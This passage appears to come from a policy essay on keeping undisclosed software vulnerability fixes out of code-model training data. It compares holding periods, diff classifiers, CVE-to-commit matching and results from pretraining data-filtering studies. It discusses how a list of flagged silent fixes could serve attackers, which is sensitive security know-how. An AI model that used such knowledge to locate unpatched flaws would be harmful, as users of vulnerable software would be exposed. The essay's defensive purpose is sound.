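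A classifier that reads the diff could find fixes without any links. But the detector in the Firefox 3 example, with 90% recall, would flag 575 of every 10,000 commits and miss nine of 88 fixes. Real detectors do worse on fixes that nobody disclosed, and many read only part of a large change. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchHolmes* that the average diff in their collection was about 15,000 tokens long, while older models such as CodeBERT accept at most 512.

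A newer language model could read the whole diff. If each of NVIDIA's 12.1 million pull requests were that long, one pass with a model priced at $1 per million tokens would cost about $180,000, which a large laboratory could afford.

The classifier compares less well with a holding period. Discarding 5.75% of ten years of commits removes as much material as holding back the most recent 210 days, assuming an even volume, and the discarded commits are lost permanently. The classifier makes more sense as a second step, applied only to commits that have passed the hold but are still fairly recent. Using it on two years of commits would remove about 1.1% of the ten-year total. It might then catch a fix like Zephyr's or gVisor's that no reasonable hold would cover, though any detector would have difficulty with a commit titled "Randomize TCP source port".

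### Checking again before training

Months can pass between collecting data and training on it, and new CVE records appear in the meantime. A developer could match these records to commits already in the collection. Some records link directly to the fix, but only 8.9% of the 359,627 CVE records in *PoCEvolve* had a GitHub patch link.

In *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find as many of the missing links as they could by following the references in each record, searching six other security databases and then searching the repositories themselves. They found fixes for 26,710 of 235,341 records, or 11.3%. When they checked samples by hand, they found the fix for more than 86% of records that linked to a Git repository and for less than 14% of the others. The 11.3% makes the problem look worse than it is for a crawler, because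 many CVEs concern products such as Windows, whose code isn't public, so no crawler would have collected their fixes.

Other researchers start from a vulnerability whose fix is known to be in a repository and test whether a program can find that fix. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several older programs on 750 vulnerabilities. The best of the trained ranking programs put the right commit first only about 23% of the time. A program that searched the web for links did much better, with a precision of 53%, but it works only if somebody has published a link.

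Yang and colleagues' system first narrows a repository to 100 candidate commits by comparing text and dates. A language-model agent is then given the whole list, reads between three and ten of the commits, and chooses one. It was right for 60% of 809 vulnerabilities, compared with 35% for the method of Storhaug and colleagues, which rates ten candidates separately and can give them all the same score. The agent reads about 97,000 tokens per vulnerability, which would cost around ten cents at $1 per million tokens.

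Dong, Susilo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Commit*, report the highest scores, and also look for fixes spread over several commits.

| Study | Vulnerabilities tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, best trained ranking program | 750 | First choice right 23% of the time |
| Yang and colleagues | 809 | First choice right 60% of the time |
| Dong and colleagues, one-commit fixes | 1,019 | Precision 93%, recall 93% |
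| Dong and colleagues, fixes in several commits | 188 | Precision 93%, recall 63% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Dong and colleagues' program, HARPOON, uses any commit identifier or issue number in the CVE record, so the record sometimes contains the answer. Their test also covers only 30 popular projects, whose records are likely to be better than average. Yang and colleagues' agent works from the written description, which is harder, and a developer would have to do the same for the many records without a link.

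HARPOON recovered every commit for 104 of the 188 vulnerabilities whose fixes spanned several commits. For the other 84, a developer who removed only the commits it found would leave part of the fix in the training set.

A long gap between fix and disclosure also makes matching harder. Seven of HARPOON's failures happened because the fix was too old to fall within the period searched. If a CVE record doesn't list the affected versions, HARPOON looks back 30 to 90 days, depending on severity, and extends the search to six months if it finds nothing. Zephyr's fix would be too old even for the extended search. The web pages that lead to a fix can also appear late. Xu and colleagues found that they were more than 100 days late for 59 of 1,295 vulnerabilities and 10 to 100 days late for another 139.

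Even perfect matching of commits to CVE records has limited use, because a flaw with a record is no longer undisclosed and silent fixes without one stay in the data. Removing a matched commit makes sense if the announcement is recent and many users haven't updated. If a classifier has already set a commit aside, a match with an old CVE is a reason to put it back, because the vulnerability has long been public. Rechecking commits against CVE records may therefore be more useful for recovering good training data than for finding undisclosed flaws.

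### Copies, and code from before and after a fix

All these designs are harder to apply when the same change also appears in forks, downstream repositories, mailing lists and web archives, because a filter that removes it from one source may leave it in the others. Comparing the changed lines catches exact copies. Looser matching is also feasible, as Ramsauer and colleagues showed with Linux commits and mailing lists, but it will still miss a fix that somebody rewrote for an older version of the software.

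Copies of the same change can also have different dates. Linux developers normally post a change to a mailing list before a maintainer commits it, so a hold on the message would end before the hold on the commit. The safest rule is to hold all matching copies until the latest release date of any of them, but then somebody can restart the hold by republishing an old commit.

Removing a diff doesn't help much if the files from before and after the fix both remain. Package registries, which distribute finished libraries, often keep every version. However, *X.js* found that the vulnerable version was no longer available for 37 of 1,738 advisories, and it now stores the vulnerable and repaired versions of each package on its own server. If a training set contains libpicto 4.1 and 4.2, anyone can compare the two. It's less clear that a model would learn the difference from reading them millions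 of documents apart, and many model developers remove near-duplicates anyway.

A consistent holding period avoids most of this. The developer rebuilds each repository as the crawler would have found it 98 days earlier and leaves out everything newer, including files, packages and messages. This is simpler than cutting out individual fixes, but it also means training on the vulnerable version of libpicto, without the four lines. A capable model might then find the flaw itself when someone asks it to review the code, but the same is true of any unfixed flaw.

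### Who should see the list of suspects?

A classifier that works well produces a list of commits that probably fix undisclosed vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to an attacker. In the Firefox 3 example, someone with the list would read 575 commits instead of 10,000 and still find 79 of the 88 fixes. At the precision of Vulnerability Spoiler Alert, 73% of the entries would be real vulnerability fixes. A laboratory that ran such a classifier over every public repository would unintentionally create a very useful collection of attack leads.

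Keeping the list secret may not be enough. If the laboratory publishes its filtered training set, anyone can compare it with the original repositories and see which commits are missing. The laboratory could remove some harmless commits as decoys, but it would lose more data. A holding period avoids the problem because it treats all recent commits alike and doesn't produce a list.

The laboratory would also have to decide whom to tell. The upstream maintainers wrote the fix but, as with Zephyr, may not have realised that it mattered for security. Downstream makers and users are at risk, but warning them all amounts to disclosure. Existing disclosure policies mostly set deadlines for a maker to fix a flaw, so they give little guidance when the fix is already public without an explanation of the flaw.

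There is precedent for reporting security fixes found in public code. Irsan and colleagues describe how companies that run vulnerability databases already monitor repositories with trained detectors, have researchers check the results, and alert developers to fixes that nobody reported. Dong and colleagues sent the previously undocumented patches they found to the CVE Program, Debian's security team and GitHub's advisory database, although those patches fixed vulnerabilities that were already public.

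Sending maintainers the raw list would be a mistake. Most of the flagged commits in the Firefox 3 example are harmless, and maintainers such as the Linux developers already have many AI-assisted reports to handle. Someone would have to check the flagged commits first, by hand or with an agent, and at the scale of a training set this could cost more than the filter. A laboratory that won't pay for those checks should probably limit who can read the list and delete it once it has built the training set.

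### What filters have achieved in other fields

Filtering works fairly well for broad subjects. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Its filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. One version discarded all of these. For the last stage of training, another version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which reduced the share discarded from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

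The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as before on other subjects. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models given other safeguards after training.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing individual tokens from training documents while keeping the rest, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the largest filtered model's skill on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, it needed about 1/30. Token filtering tolerated classifier mistakes, provided the classifier was set to flag more text. A developer could apply this method to code by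 hiding the changed lines of a suspicious commit and keeping the rest of the file.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to improve on filtering by combining a filtered training set with steps that push the model away from medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. To apply this to undisclosed flaws, a laboratory would have to collect the suspicious commits and train against them, which means keeping and using a list it might prefer to delete.

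Other researchers confine unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training, then remove those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites an experiment in which such a method still worked when only half of the harmful samples were labelled, a case where filtering fails. The method works because the model stores unlabelled material alongside similar labelled material. It is doubtful that this would help with vulnerabilities, since a flaw in an image library has little in common with one in a mail server.

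None of these results transfers easily to undisclosed vulnerabilities. Documents about viruses share a vocabulary and depend on one another, so a model that has read few of them lacks the background to work out the rest. A model that has never read the libpicto fix lacks only one fact, because it still knows how image files work and what a missing bounds check looks like. Genomes are also labelled by species, while silent fixes have no comparable label. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), which can be identified by species.

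The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A single undisclosed flaw is a very narrow target, though it is a piece of knowledge and not a behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update adds that it is hard to be sure of removing every harmful document from a very large dataset. Missing a few documents may not matter much for biology, but each missed commit leaves one vulnerability fully described in the training data.

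*Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the summaries of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the summary that contained the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this effect but failed when an attacker also retrained the model. In biology, an attacker would have to find the right papers and might need a great many of them, whereas the libpicto fix is four lines long and anyone can paste it into a prompt.

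### Is it worth doing?

A developer loses little by waiting a few months before training on new commits. A model can learn the same general skills from older commits, the next model can train on whatever this one left out, and the delay takes hardly any computing. The case for waiting is strongest for open-weight models, because a company can't recall copies that people have downloaded. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can block certain answers or withdraw the model.

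The main drawback of waiting is outdated knowledge. Programmers want help with the current version of a library, and a model trained on older code may recommend a release with a known flaw, such as libpicto 4.1 if its training data doesn't include 4.2. Internet access reduces this problem, because a coding agent can look up the latest version before writing code. But it also lets an attacker's agent read the newest commits, so a filter would protect little in practice.

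Permanently removing every suspected fix from training data could do more harm than holding them back for a period and then including them all. If developers removed them permanently, general-purpose models might get worse at repairing code and at helping defenders find silent fixes, while attackers could still train their own models on the public commits.

Holding data back for about 98 days seems reasonable for open-weight models and for anyone who releases a model within weeks of collecting the data. It takes little effort, creates no list of targets, and covers most ordinary patch gaps. A classifier is much harder to justify. It would mainly catch silent fixes, which detectors are worst at recognising and models are unlikely to memorise, and it would leave the laboratory with a dangerous list of targets. Recent tracker entries deserve stricter treatment than commits because they can explain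 a flaw that nobody has fixed. A developer could leave out security reports until the tracker shows a released fix, and delete any that become private again.

### How to test a filter fairly

A fair test would run the filter on repositories and trackers as they stood on a past date, using only the information available then, and compare its decisions with the vulnerabilities disclosed afterwards. By December 2026, the archive behind The Stack v2, dated 6 September 2023, would allow comparison with more than three years of later disclosures. A crawl from June 2025 would reflect current habits better, but would allow only about 17 months, too few to include the vulnerabilities that take longest to be disclosed.

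Everything the filter uses has to come from before the crawl date, including the vulnerability records that supply a classifier's training labels. Any language model in the filter also needs a knowledge cutoff before that date, or it may recognise a fix because the advisory was in its training data. The filter needs commit messages as they stood on that date, because Apache projects that use Subversion add CVE numbers to old log entries. It can't use links to private tracker entries unless someone recorded which entries were private on the crawl date. Few archives are likely to have this information, so researchers may have to start recording it now for a test next year.

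The test should include every commit in the chosen projects, so that each kind of commit appears in its natural proportion. Storhaug and colleagues' dataset, with more than 8 million commits from 3,708 repositories, shows that a test on this scale is possible. The test should also exclude other copies of any fix used to train the detector, which means matching forks and backports first.

Researchers would then choose a realistic model release date, perhaps 90 days after the crawl, and count the flaws that were still undisclosed or unfixed on that day. Flaws that had been disclosed and whose fixes had reached users by then shouldn't count in the filter's favour, because waiting would have dealt with them anyway. For each design, they would measure the share of the remaining flaws it kept out of the training set, with every copy removed, and the share of ordinary commits it delayed or discarded.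 A classifier should have to keep out more of these flaws than a plain holding period that delays or discards the same amount of data.

Some security fixes never get a CVE record, so later CVE records can't identify every fix that a filter missed. Experts would have to read a random sample of the commits that the filter let through, which is slow when fixes are rare. If fixes were as common as in Firefox 3 and the filter caught 90% of them, a sample of 1,000 admitted commits would contain about one missed fix. The experts would therefore need to read tens of thousands of commits to measure the filter's recall with any confidence.
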